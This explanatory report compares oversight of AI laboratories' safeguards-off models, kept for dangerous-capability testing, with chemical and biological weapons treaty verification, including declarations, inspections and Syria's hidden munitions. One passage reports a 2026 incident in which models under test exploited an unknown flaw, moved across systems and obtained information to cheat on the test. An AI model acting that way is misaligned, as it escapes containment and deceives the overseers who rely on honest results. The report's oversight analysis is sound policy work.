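# Confidential oversight of dangerous AI capabilities held for defensive testing

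## What is held, who is told, and what can be checked

Under confidential oversight, an organisation that keeps something dangerous reports it to an official body and lets that body check the report, while the public learns few of the details. Governments have run versions of this for decades for chemicals, germs and nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, allows each member state to keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for a few purposes, including defence research. The same problem now arises with software, because some AI laboratories keep models that could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network, partly to find out how serious the danger is and to build defences against it.

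A holding is any dangerous material, model or model version that an organisation keeps, even without using or releasing it. Work on a dangerous thing has what the Convention calls a protective purpose when it directly relates to defending against that thing. The overseer is whichever body has the right to receive reports or to inspect, such as an international inspectorate, a regulator, a government institute or an appointed auditor. A confidential declaration is a formal statement of holdings shown to the overseer but not to the public.

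### Models, weights and safeguards

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

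Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone who copies them therefore has the model, provided they also have computers to run it on. Copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with training.

Some safeguards are in a model's weights, and others are outside them. Developers build safeguards into the weights in a second stage of training, which rewards some answers and penalises others so that the model learns to refuse certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system, which is the finished product a developer builds around one or more models. A system may include a filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user, but a thief who takes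 only the weights gets the model without that filter.

A developer can therefore produce a safeguards-off model in two ways. It can make a version without the trained refusals, called "helpful-only", or run an ordinary version with the filters switched off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges a helpful-only version with no safeguards, as well as "snapshots" of the model from different points in training. A month earlier, Anthropic had released a single model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards against high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. The two methods make it harder to count safeguards-off models. A helpful-only version is a distinct set of weights, so an inspector could in principle find the file. When only the configuration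 differs, the file alone may not show whether a laboratory holds a safeguards-off model, and the inspector has to look at how the laboratory runs it and for whom.

### Why a laboratory needs one

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides the testing of dangerous models into two parts. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or giving usable instructions for a weapon. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model is inclined to use such abilities for harm. Refusals interfere with the capability test, because a tester who asks a well-guarded model for help with a pathogen and is refused learns little about how good the help would have been. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* gives this as a reason for keeping models that comply with every request, however harmful.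 *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about outside testers, who may miss a capability altogether if they can only use a version with guardrails.

The hidden ability matters even if the public version refuses, because refusals sometimes fail. According to the second "key update" to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Weights can also leak. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore treats a test without safeguards as an estimate of the harm that an adversary with unrestricted access could do. The estimate could be too low if the testers don't draw out everything the model can do.

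The same research group tried to compare four commercial models before and after safeguards in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), but had no access to the versions without safeguards. As a substitute, the researchers tested the models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to set off the filters. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, scored highest, at 70 to 75 per cent. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be poisoner might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. The models are old now, and Bowen and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept. But two models with about the same knowledge responded very differently to dangerous requests, which makes it hard to defend reporting only knowledge or only compliance.

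A test can also involve many people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran on biological weapons. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The participants were contractors from two outside firms. People who do not work for the laboratory may therefore use a model held for testing, and an overseer who asks only where the model is stored would miss them.

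### Four facts and three audiences

There are at least four separate things to know about a holding: that it exists, where it is, how the laboratory made it and keeps it, and what the tests on it found. Laboratories already treat these separately, though people arguing about secrecy tend to assume they must be published or withheld together. Anthropic has published the existence of the helpful-only Opus 5 and some of its findings, including that this version remained well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign on its own. The company is more guarded about how it makes its models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Findings can also be published in part, as in the "Redacted Risk Report" that Anthropic links to in its September 2026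 system card for the successors to those two models.

Three audiences might want these facts: the overseer, other governments or competing companies, and the public. A fact that is harmless to give to one of them can be reckless to give to another. An overseer needs a site's address to inspect it, but a foreign intelligence service could use the same address to plan a break-in. The public has less use for the address than it would if the laboratory held germs, because a leaked file endangers the laboratory's neighbours no more than anyone else.

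Rivals learn whatever the public learns, but a fact given to an overseer can stay there if the overseer keeps it safe. Confidential declarations are designed to use this difference. Aggregate reporting is a middle course in which the holder or the overseer publishes totals and findings without identifying sites. Some governments do this with plutonium, publishing annual statements of how much unirradiated civil plutonium they hold (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022).

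"Not published" and "not declared" are different conditions. A laboratory may publish nothing about a model and still have given its regulator the number of copies, their addresses and the test results. It may also disclose in a system card that a helpful-only version exists without saying how many copies there are or where they are kept, and without giving anyone the right to inspect them. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, defines nuclear material as undeclared only when a state had a duty to declare it and did not. By that standard, a laboratory in a country with no reporting law has no undeclared models, however many it keeps to itself, because no rule says which holdings it must declare.

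### Correct and complete

Checking that every item on an inventory is accurate does not show that the inventory is complete. Suppose a couple insure the contents of their house, and an assessor confirms that everything on their list is there, down to the serial number on the television. If the couple left out a cellar full of stolen bicycles, this check would not reveal it.

The inventory is correct but incomplete. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything that had to be declared. These need different kinds of checking. The assessor can test correctness by going through the list line by line, but even a careful check of the list won't reveal the cellar. Finding it requires evidence that the couple did not select, such as a floor plan with an unexplained staircase, an electricity bill that is too high, or something a neighbour says.

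Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem. For years the IAEA concentrated on material at sites that states had declared, until it emerged that some states with full inspection agreements had undeclared material at undeclared sites. In 1993 the agency began a programme to improve its ability to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a new model agreement, the Additional Protocol. The IAEA (2013) describes checking both as its right and its obligation, so that there is credible assurance that no declared material has been diverted and no undeclared activity exists. The *Safeguards Glossary* states that absolute assurance is not possible, and safeguards rely on the risk of early detection to deter violations.

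AI weights make both checks harder in one respect, because someone can copy them without removing the original. If someone takes uranium from a store, a careful stocktake can reveal the loss. An overseer who visits a laboratory and finds every declared copy of the weights present has confirmed the declaration, but has learned almost nothing about whether another copy exists.

### Secrecy and its costs

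The argument for secrecy is that nobody can recall a stolen model. A company can withdraw a product or patch a filter, but once someone else has the weights of a safeguards-off model, no later improvement in the company's defences affects that copy. The thief does not even have to learn how to get round refusals. Because theft cannot be undone, making it even slightly easier is a serious risk. A list of sites, machines and security arrangements would make it a good deal easier, and would also help a saboteur.

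Methods need protection as well. Charnock and colleagues point out that detailed records of a laboratory's own tests might reveal hazardous information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards, so a report meant to reassure the public could help an attacker. Competitors could copy training methods that were expensive to develop. Overseers could also leak information. Testers who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and a tester with deep enough access can work out parts of a model's design from its raw outputs.

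This is a strong case for secrecy from the public and rivals. It is a weaker case for secrecy from an overseer, because there are ways to let someone examine something without handing it over. Charnock and colleagues list several: access through an interface that leaves the weights on the company's own servers, accounts that expire, logs of everything a visitor does, and on-site reading rooms. They think these can probably contain the risk, but they base much of their confidence on practice in other industries and acknowledge that some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for wide use.

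The case for disclosure starts from diversion. Under the IAEA's full agreements, this means taking nuclear material out of peaceful use to make weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to prove what missing material was for. Purpose is even harder to establish for a model, because nothing in the weights marks them as defensive. The same helpful-only version that answers a tester's questions could help plan a real attack, a worry Charnock and colleagues raise about a malicious evaluator. Whether the purpose is protective depends entirely on what people do with the model, and outsiders who can't see that have to rely on the laboratory's own account.

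Outsiders have a claim to know that tests of dangerous AI capabilities take place, because they may bear the damage if one goes wrong. They cannot prepare for such an accident if they don't know about the tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites OpenAI's preliminary account of a 2026 incident in which models under test exploited an unknown software flaw, moved across systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

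Secrecy can also hurt a laboratory that has done nothing wrong. To outsiders, defensive work on biological misuse looks much like offensive work, because both use the same models, ask the same questions and happen behind locked doors. If a rival government accuses the laboratory of building a weapon, a denial won't prove its innocence, because a guilty laboratory would deny it too. Declaring the work beforehand helps only if the accuser trusts whoever received the declaration, and a foreign government may not trust the laboratory's own regulator.

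When a confidential inspection finds nothing, the public cannot tell whether the inspectors looked hard, looked briefly or never went. Inspectors who depend on the holder for access have some reason to be agreeable, and if nobody sees their work, nobody will complain when it becomes less thorough. Publishing some details, such as the length of an inspection, can help outsiders judge the inspectors without revealing anything about the holding or helping a thief. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Because Anthropic published how long the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo had with its Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues could report that it was less than a week.

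Deciding how much to disclose is harder for test findings than for addresses or inspection times. If the public is told only that a model exceeded a danger threshold, attackers learn little except which model is worth stealing, but the public has little basis for challenging the finding. A full transcript would let independent scientists judge the quality of the test, but it might also contain instructions for causing the harm being tested for.

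### An invented laboratory

Brackwell, a hypothetical company, develops large AI models. It has made a version of its newest model with the safeguards off, to measure how much the model could help someone misuse biology and to improve the filters on the version it sells. Brackwell keeps three copies of this safeguards-off version, two at its main site and one at a site in another city.

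## Chemical defence research under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, lets governments make small amounts of chemical agents for defensive testing, because the only way to be sure that a gas mask stops sarin is to test it against sarin. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, receives the states' declarations and sends inspectors to check them. If Brackwell made nerve agent instead of software, the OPCW would already have its address, floor plans and an inventory of its equipment. Defence laboratories have worked under this arrangement for almost thirty years, long enough to leave a record of what it catches and misses.

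### What a state may make, and where

The Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and includes nerve agents such as sarin and blister agents such as mustard gas. Under Part VI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state may make, acquire, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in types and amounts that those purposes justify. It may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time, and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

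Taking agent out of old weapons stocks counts as acquiring it. States have done this on a modest scale. In its report on the Convention's implementation in 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 2.913 tonnes withdrawn for permitted purposes before the last declared stockpile was destroyed in July 2023. A one-tonne limit is loose for substances that can kill in milligram doses, but the rules on where a state may produce them are much tighter.

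| Place of production | Purposes | Yearly limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility (one per state) | All four | The one-tonne national ceiling | Yes |
| One further protective facility | Protective only | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Over 100 g, up to 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

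At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres, a total that five vessels of the maximum size would reach. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. Limits on vessel size are useful to inspectors because the size can't easily change between visits, whereas inspectors rely on the operator to report how much was produced last year. Small vessels also make it slow to build up a military quantity.

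The exemption for small laboratories never covers protective work. A hospital chemist can make 90 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for cancer research without anyone having to tell the OPCW, but a defence chemist who needs a single gram to test a mask has to make it at one of the two declared facilities. The negotiators presumably gave defence no exemption because it is the purpose that most resembles weapons work.

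Part VI leaves a gap around laboratories that use an agent without making it, because its declaration and inspection duties apply to places of production. If the small-scale facility sends 50 grams to a test laboratory elsewhere in the country, the producer's yearly declaration lists the laboratory as a recipient, with the quantity and purpose, but the laboratory doesn't file a declaration of its own. Inspectors would know that the laboratory had the agent but would have no routine right to inspect it. An AI regulator that registered only the companies that train models would similarly miss outside testers, like the contractors in Anthropic's weapons trial.

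### What governments have to declare

At least 180 days before work starts on a new small-scale facility, a state must give the OPCW its precise location and a detailed technical description, including diagrams and an equipment inventory. For the second protective facility, the state gives the name, location and whatever technical description the OPCW requests, and identifies the facility as protective. Changes to either also require 180 days' notice. Before a new facility opens, the state and the OPCW must conclude a facility agreement that sets out how inspections will work.

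After that the state files two declarations a year. The first, due at least 90 days before the year begins, lists each chemical the state expects to make, the quantity and the purpose. The second, due within 90 days of the year's end, gives the quantity made, any ingredients listed in the Convention's schedules, how much the facility used and why, what it sent elsewhere and to whom, the largest amount stored at any point and the amount left on the last day. The state must also describe its production methods for protective work, but not for medical or pharmaceutical production outside the small-scale facility.

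Shipments abroad get a further check. A state may send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another member state, the recipient may not pass it on to a third state, and both governments normally have to notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand. Each also reports the shipment in its yearly declaration. If one government omits a shipment, the other's report can reveal it, which gives the OPCW some evidence of whether declarations are complete. For 2023, 17 states declared 29 such transfers, and both sides had notified and declared 28 of them.

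For the less dangerous chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3, the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of 807 transfers above the reporting threshold (70 per cent). Most of these are presumably bookkeeping differences, but they make a false declaration hard to spot. Schedule 1 may have fewer discrepancies partly because there are so few transfers to reconcile.

Declarations also depend on the list being up to date. In 2018 a Novichok nerve agent killed Dawn Sturgess in England. The UK blames Russia for the attack in the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Novichok agents were not in Schedule 1 at the time. Member states agreed to add them in 2019, the first change to the lists since the treaty began, and the addition took effect on 7 June 2020. Using an unlisted poison as a weapon had always been illegal, but a defence laboratory could make one for tests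 without a Schedule 1 declaration.

Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state that was already working with the newly listed chemicals at an undeclared facility, and meant to continue, had until 2 October 2020 to declare the facility. Its first annual declaration had to cover activity only from 7 June onwards, so the OPCW received no account of earlier work. An AI law that defines dangerous models by a list of abilities would need revising far more often than the Convention's list of chemicals, which was revised once in 22 years.

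### Four kilograms for testing filters

Suppose a state wants to make 4 kg of nerve agent a year to test gas-mask filters, starting on 1 January 2028 in a new building. The amount is under 10 kg, so the state can use its second protective facility. By early July 2027, it sends the OPCW the facility's name, location and technical description. It concludes the facility agreement before the facility begins operating. By 2 October 2027, it files the forecast, which gives the chemical's name, structural formula and registry number, the 4 kg to be made, the planned production months, and the purpose, filter testing.

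The first full account is due by 31 March 2029. Suppose the state reports 4 kg made, 3.2 kg used in tests, 0.3 kg sent to another laboratory in the country and 0.5 kg in the store on 31 December. Those figures add up, and inspectors can weigh what is in the store, allowing for any changes since then. They can check the production figure against the ingredients bought and the batch records. The 0.3 kg should match the other laboratory's receipt, though inspectors may have to rely on a copy.

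The 3.2 kg used in testing is harder to verify because none of it is left to weigh. If each test uses 20 grams, 3.2 kg is enough for 160 tests, which should have produced test results, waste records and filter orders. If there are records for only 90 tests, which would have used 1.8 kg, the state still has to account for 1.4 kg. Somebody who wanted to divert agent would probably do so by recording tests that never happened, and would also need to forge the supporting records.

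Part VI requires inspectors to verify that this facility makes only the Schedule 1 chemicals it has declared, that the quantities are correct and consistent with the needs of the declared purpose, and that nobody diverts the chemicals to another use. Inspectors may therefore ask why testing filters takes 4 kg when 1 kg would do. At the single small-scale facility, the stated aim is only to verify that the quantities are correctly declared and stay within a tonne. The state must still be able to justify the amount, but the inspectors' task there does not include checking need, so a government could avoid their question by making its 4 kg at that facility.

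If inspectors find agent production that the state failed to report as required, they record an "issue requiring further attention" and ask for a corrected declaration. The OPCW keeps the file open until it receives the correction. This mild response suits administrative oversights, and the OPCW's governing bodies can go further when they suspect something more serious. An inspection that finds no problems supports the state's account of the inspected building, but does not show that its declaration is complete.

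### How often the inspectors come

At the end of 2024 there were 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 24 states. The OPCW inspected 11 of them that year, or 39 per cent, compared with 3 per cent of the ordinary organic chemical plants open to inspection. Each visit took about 21 inspector-days, compared with about eight at the ordinary plants. Of the OPCW's 200 industry inspections that year, 11 led to issues requiring further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the declarations include more information. These totals aren't broken down by schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether the Schedule 1 facilities did better or worse than the ordinary plants.

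Such figures also reach the public late. The OPCW's report covering 2024 is dated 27 November 2025. The report covering 2025 was due for review at the conference of member states that opened on 23 November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority's guide for British firms, the OPCW gives at least 24 hours' notice before its team lands in the country to inspect a Schedule 1 site, and there is no limit on how long the inspection may last. British officials meet the team at the airport, check its equipment against an approved list and escort it throughout. The inspectors work from a room on the site that they lock and seal whenever they leave it. A day's warning would give a dishonest laboratory time to move a flask, but rewriting a year of purchase orders and batch logs would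 take longer. The same warning would help a dishonest holder of an AI model more, since deleting a file takes seconds and the logs may be on the same machines.

A cheat could also take advantage of predictable inspection dates. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists every OPCW inspection in Britain since 1997. Inspectors visited the country's only declared Schedule 1 facility in every odd-numbered year from 2013 to 2025, and in no even-numbered year. This pattern may result from a selection method that takes account of when a site was last inspected. Although inspectors can examine records from the skipped years on their next visit, a manager at the facility could reasonably expect no inspection in 2026.

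### A named site and an unnamed state

The British government states in a report to Parliament that the facility is at Porton Down, home of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The report also gives the date on which the government sent each declaration to the OPCW. In 2025 the government licensed 11 organisations to work with Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes, two of which could produce them. With a few exemptions, British law requires a licence even to possess these chemicals, so the national register includes users not covered by the OPCW's production rules. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero does not publish quantities or name the agents at Porton Down.

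Other governments disclose less about their sites, but the OPCW publishes some information about most of them. Its *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2024) lists the countries that filed their Schedule 1 forecasts for 2025 on time, including China, India, Pakistan, Singapore and the United States. Of the 24 states with declared facilities, 21 met the deadline. The document does not name the other three.

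Eight countries have declared that they once possessed chemical weapons. In its reports, the OPCW names Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria and the United States, but calls the eighth "a State Party" because its government asked for the name to be treated as highly protected information. Arms-control specialists have long identified it as South Korea, which has not confirmed this.

The inspectors have always known the identity of the unnamed country. They verified the destruction of everything it declared, as they did for the other seven countries, and its weapons are included in the published total of more than 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category. This is fairly good evidence that confidential declaration can work. The overseer could do its whole job, and a government that might otherwise have stayed outside the treaty, or lied about its weapons, could disarm without admitting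 publicly that it had them. Outsiders cannot know whether the government would have cooperated without secrecy. The sec­recy is of doubtful value now, because many people can guess which country it is.

The example of Porton Down suggests that a laboratory's location needs less secrecy than holders tend to claim. Porton Down is a military laboratory that relies on fences and guards, and its address has been public for generations. Publishing the address of an AI laboratory with weaker physical security might be riskier, but the laboratory should then improve its security rather than hide its location.

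### Keeping the declarations secret

The Convention's Confidentiality Annex covers the information that states hand over. Information becomes confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's director-general judges that releasing it could do damage. The OPCW then classifies it as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, according to how serious the damage from a leak would be. OPCW staff may see only what they need for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave.

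Under the annex, confidential information in initial and annual declarations routinely goes to other member states as well as the OPCW, since each state has given up chemical weapons on condition that the rest do too. The recipients have to protect it. A rival government can therefore learn a good deal about a declared defence programme, more than the citizens of the country that runs it. This is deliberate, and it lets a state that does honest work reassure those most likely to suspect it. It also means that one careless government can expose the information.

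According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), a state must send confidential information through a secure electronic system or have an official deliver it in person. At the end of 2024, only 66 of the 193 member states had registered users on the electronic system, though many of the others have little to declare.

States also send the OPCW a yearly report on their national programmes for protection against chemical weapons, under a different article of the Convention. Britain filed its report for 2024 on 4 April 2025, about two weeks after its main declaration. This report is meant to make defence programmes more transparent, and could cover work on masks, detectors or medical treatment that produces no agent. It is much weaker than a Part VI declaration, because no routine inspection follows it and nobody checks it against a store or a batch record. (Biological defence research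 has no international inspectors.) The state with the 4 kg of nerve agent would file both, but inspectors would check only its figures for the agent.

In the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the deputy director-general defended the organisation's secrecy rules as necessary for its unusually intrusive inspections. States will open a sensitive building only if they trust inspectors to keep what they see confidential. Two episodes connected with 2018 have tested that trust.

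An inspectorate that collects many holders' secrets in one place gives attackers a single target. In April 2018, while the OPCW was working on the Novichok poisoning in England and an attack in the Syrian town of Douma, four Russian military intelligence officers parked a hired car at a hotel beside its headquarters, with equipment in the boot for breaking into wireless networks. Dutch military intelligence caught them, the Netherlands expelled them, and the Dutch government made the case public that October. Russia denied wrongdoing. The OPCW had depended on its host country's security service to stop the attempt. An AI regulator with a register of models and addresses would create the same risk.

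In March 2019 the OPCW's investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in the town of Douma. That May an internal engineering assessment leaked online. It cast doubt on whether the gas cylinders had fallen from the air, and leaks of more internal documents followed. In February 2020 outside investigators reported that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. The director-general, Fernando Arias, stood by the OPCW's conclusions and said that the two were not whistleblowers and had played a smaller part in the Douma investigation than they claimed. The two inspectors maintained that managers had disregarded contrary evidence.

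The inquiry concerned the leak, so its findings couldn't settle the scientific dispute, and people who distrusted the OPCW had no reason to change their minds. In 2023 a separate OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The evidence for the OPCW's account is strong, but the way it handled the disagreement did harm. When an inspectorate keeps internal disagreement secret and it leaks anyway, it looks like a cover-up even if the majority was right. The OPCW could have published the dissent and its reasons for rejecting it without revealing any state's secrets.

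### Syria's missing weapons

Syria has been the hardest test of whether declarations under the Convention are complete. It joined in 2013 to avert American air strikes after a chemical attack at Ghouta, near Damascus. AP (2026) reports that Bashar al-Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. It also declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. An international operation destroyed the declared chemicals.

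The OPCW began to doubt Syria's declaration almost at once. From 2014 a team of its specialists compared Syria's statements with one another and with other evidence, and raised 26 issues about gaps and contradictions. By the end of 2024 it had resolved seven, and the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agent and weapons. Under this questioning Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six more chemical warfare agents and a substantial amount of munitions. Year after year the OPCW told its member states that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

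Access to declared buildings was not enough to resolve what inspectors found in Syria, because they also needed an explanation from the people who worked there. The Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, had ordered inspections twice a year at each of two sites of Syria's military research centre, with access to every room. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites, Barzah. Six years later, on their eleventh round of visits, they still had no technical explanation from Syria that would let them close the question.

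Assad fled Syria in December 2024. By July 2025, the OPCW (2025) had "no doubt" that his government had continuously tried, without success, to mislead it about the extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme. The new authorities let inspectors into places they had never reached.

More than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared may have played a part in Syria's chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, and the OPCW plans to visit them all. By March 2026 it had visited 20 locations, interviewed people from the programme and taken 19 samples (OPCW, 2026). In January the Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages.

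The weapons turned up in May 2026, at undeclared sites in the north, the centre and the coastal region. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) reports that Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those Assad's forces used at Latamneh in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used at Ghouta in 2013. There were also ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. The similarity to the Latamneh bombs is especially troubling because Syria was supposed to have declared all its chemical weapons four years before that attack.

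In June the new government corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions. On 9 July the Executive Council restored the rights Syria had lost in April 2021, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August and, in a search that is still under way, identified what is probably more production or weapons equipment in early November.

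Russia disputes the OPCW's reading. UN News' *Syria* reports that Russia's delegate objected at the Security Council to how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame for the finds, and said that the organisation had long ago compromised itself. Still, the OPCW was right for more than a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete. It could establish this from documents, samples and contradictions, but it could not find the missing bombs until Syria had a government that wanted them found.

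### The inspection that nobody has requested

Under the Convention, any member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, including at undeclared sites. The inspected state gets only 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. The inspection may last up to 84 hours, with a larger team that can work around the clock. The Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

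An inspection request could send foreign inspectors into a missile factory or a company's most valuable plant, so the Convention provides for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the check. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random instead of entering them all. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means.

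Choosing rooms at random is the cleverest of these measures, because the host keeps most rooms private but can't know in advance which ones it will have to open. Covering equipment also works well in chemical inspections, since a shroud over a guidance system doesn't hide traces of nerve agent on the floor. Concealment would help less with an AI model, because inspectors would need to examine the computer that the host wants to log off.

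The host also has more than 12 hours to conceal evidence. The two sides may argue about the boundary of the site, and the host can wait up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before letting them inside, though it must monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. It would be difficult to move tonnes of chemical agent and scrub a building in four and a half days, but easy to copy a model's weights to a drive and wipe the original.

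No state had ever requested a challenge inspection when the UK National Authority wrote its guide, and the OPCW received no request in 2024. Even the long dispute over Syria was handled through special decisions of the Executive Council instead. States have reason to be reluctant, since an accuser may have to reveal how it came by its suspicion, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a request in return. The possibility of an inspection may deter some cheating, but there is no good way to measure that. Britain and several other states have held practice challenge inspections with the OPCW.

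## Biological defence research under the Biological Weapons Convention

The campus at Porton Down also has laboratories that study dangerous bacteria and viruses for defence. OPCW inspectors can weigh the nerve agent held on the campus, but no international inspector has a right to look in these laboratories' freezers. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has 189 member states, but no international organisation implements it, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) acknowledges. The unit is an office in Geneva that runs meetings and collects forms, and in 2022 the member states agreed to enlarge it from three people to four.

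### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I of the treaty forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work, such as making vaccines, prevents disease. The treaty doesn't define "protective", list specific germs or set a quantity limit like the one-tonne limit for chemicals.

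CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily report on the treaty's meetings, calls this rule the general purpose criterion. The rule covers germs that nobody has discovered yet, so it avoids the Novichok problem, in which a new poison was missing from the list. But an official who suspects a laboratory of holding too much has no set limit to compare its stock with.

Because germs multiply, a limit on how much a laboratory stores would reveal little about how much it could grow in a month. Outsiders therefore have to infer intent from ambiguous clues, such as the scale of the equipment, who pays for the work and whether the scientists publish. Fluegel (2025) points out in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the equipment and processes for making a medicine can also make a weapon, and that some specialists now doubt whether true verification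 is possible.

Article I doesn't mention research, so states can argue about when a defence laboratory's permitted research becomes forbidden development. Its second paragraph bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and contains no exception for protective purposes.

A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Russia did both in 2022, claiming that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work. The United States and Ukraine denied it, and Fluegel describes the Russian campaign as disinformation. When Russia asked the Council for an investigation, only China voted with it, while three members voted against and ten abstained. The request failed, but the two accused governments had no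 inspectors' report to refute the accusation.

### The yearly forms

In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, while the United States correctly suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory. The dispute was still unresolved in 1986, when the treaty's members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". These exchanges, called confidence-building measures, now use six forms, which are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. UNODA's *How to submit*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, lists the forms by letter.

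In the first part of Form A, governments list their maximum-containment laboratories, where staff handle the most dangerous germs in sealed suits or cabinets. They give each laboratory's name, address, source of funding and floor area, with a general description of its work. In the second part, they state whether the country has a biological defence programme, what its aims are, how much it costs and what share of the money goes to contractors. For each facility that devotes a substantial proportion of its resources to the programme, they also give the address, staff numbers, budget, publication policy and types of germ studied.

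The form covers a biological defence laboratory's staff numbers and floor space, but not how much of any germ it made, used or had left at the end of the year. By contrast, the state with 4 kg of nerve agent has to account for it in a way that inspectors can check against batch records. A company whose defence work is a small part of its business may also fall below the "substantial proportion" threshold.

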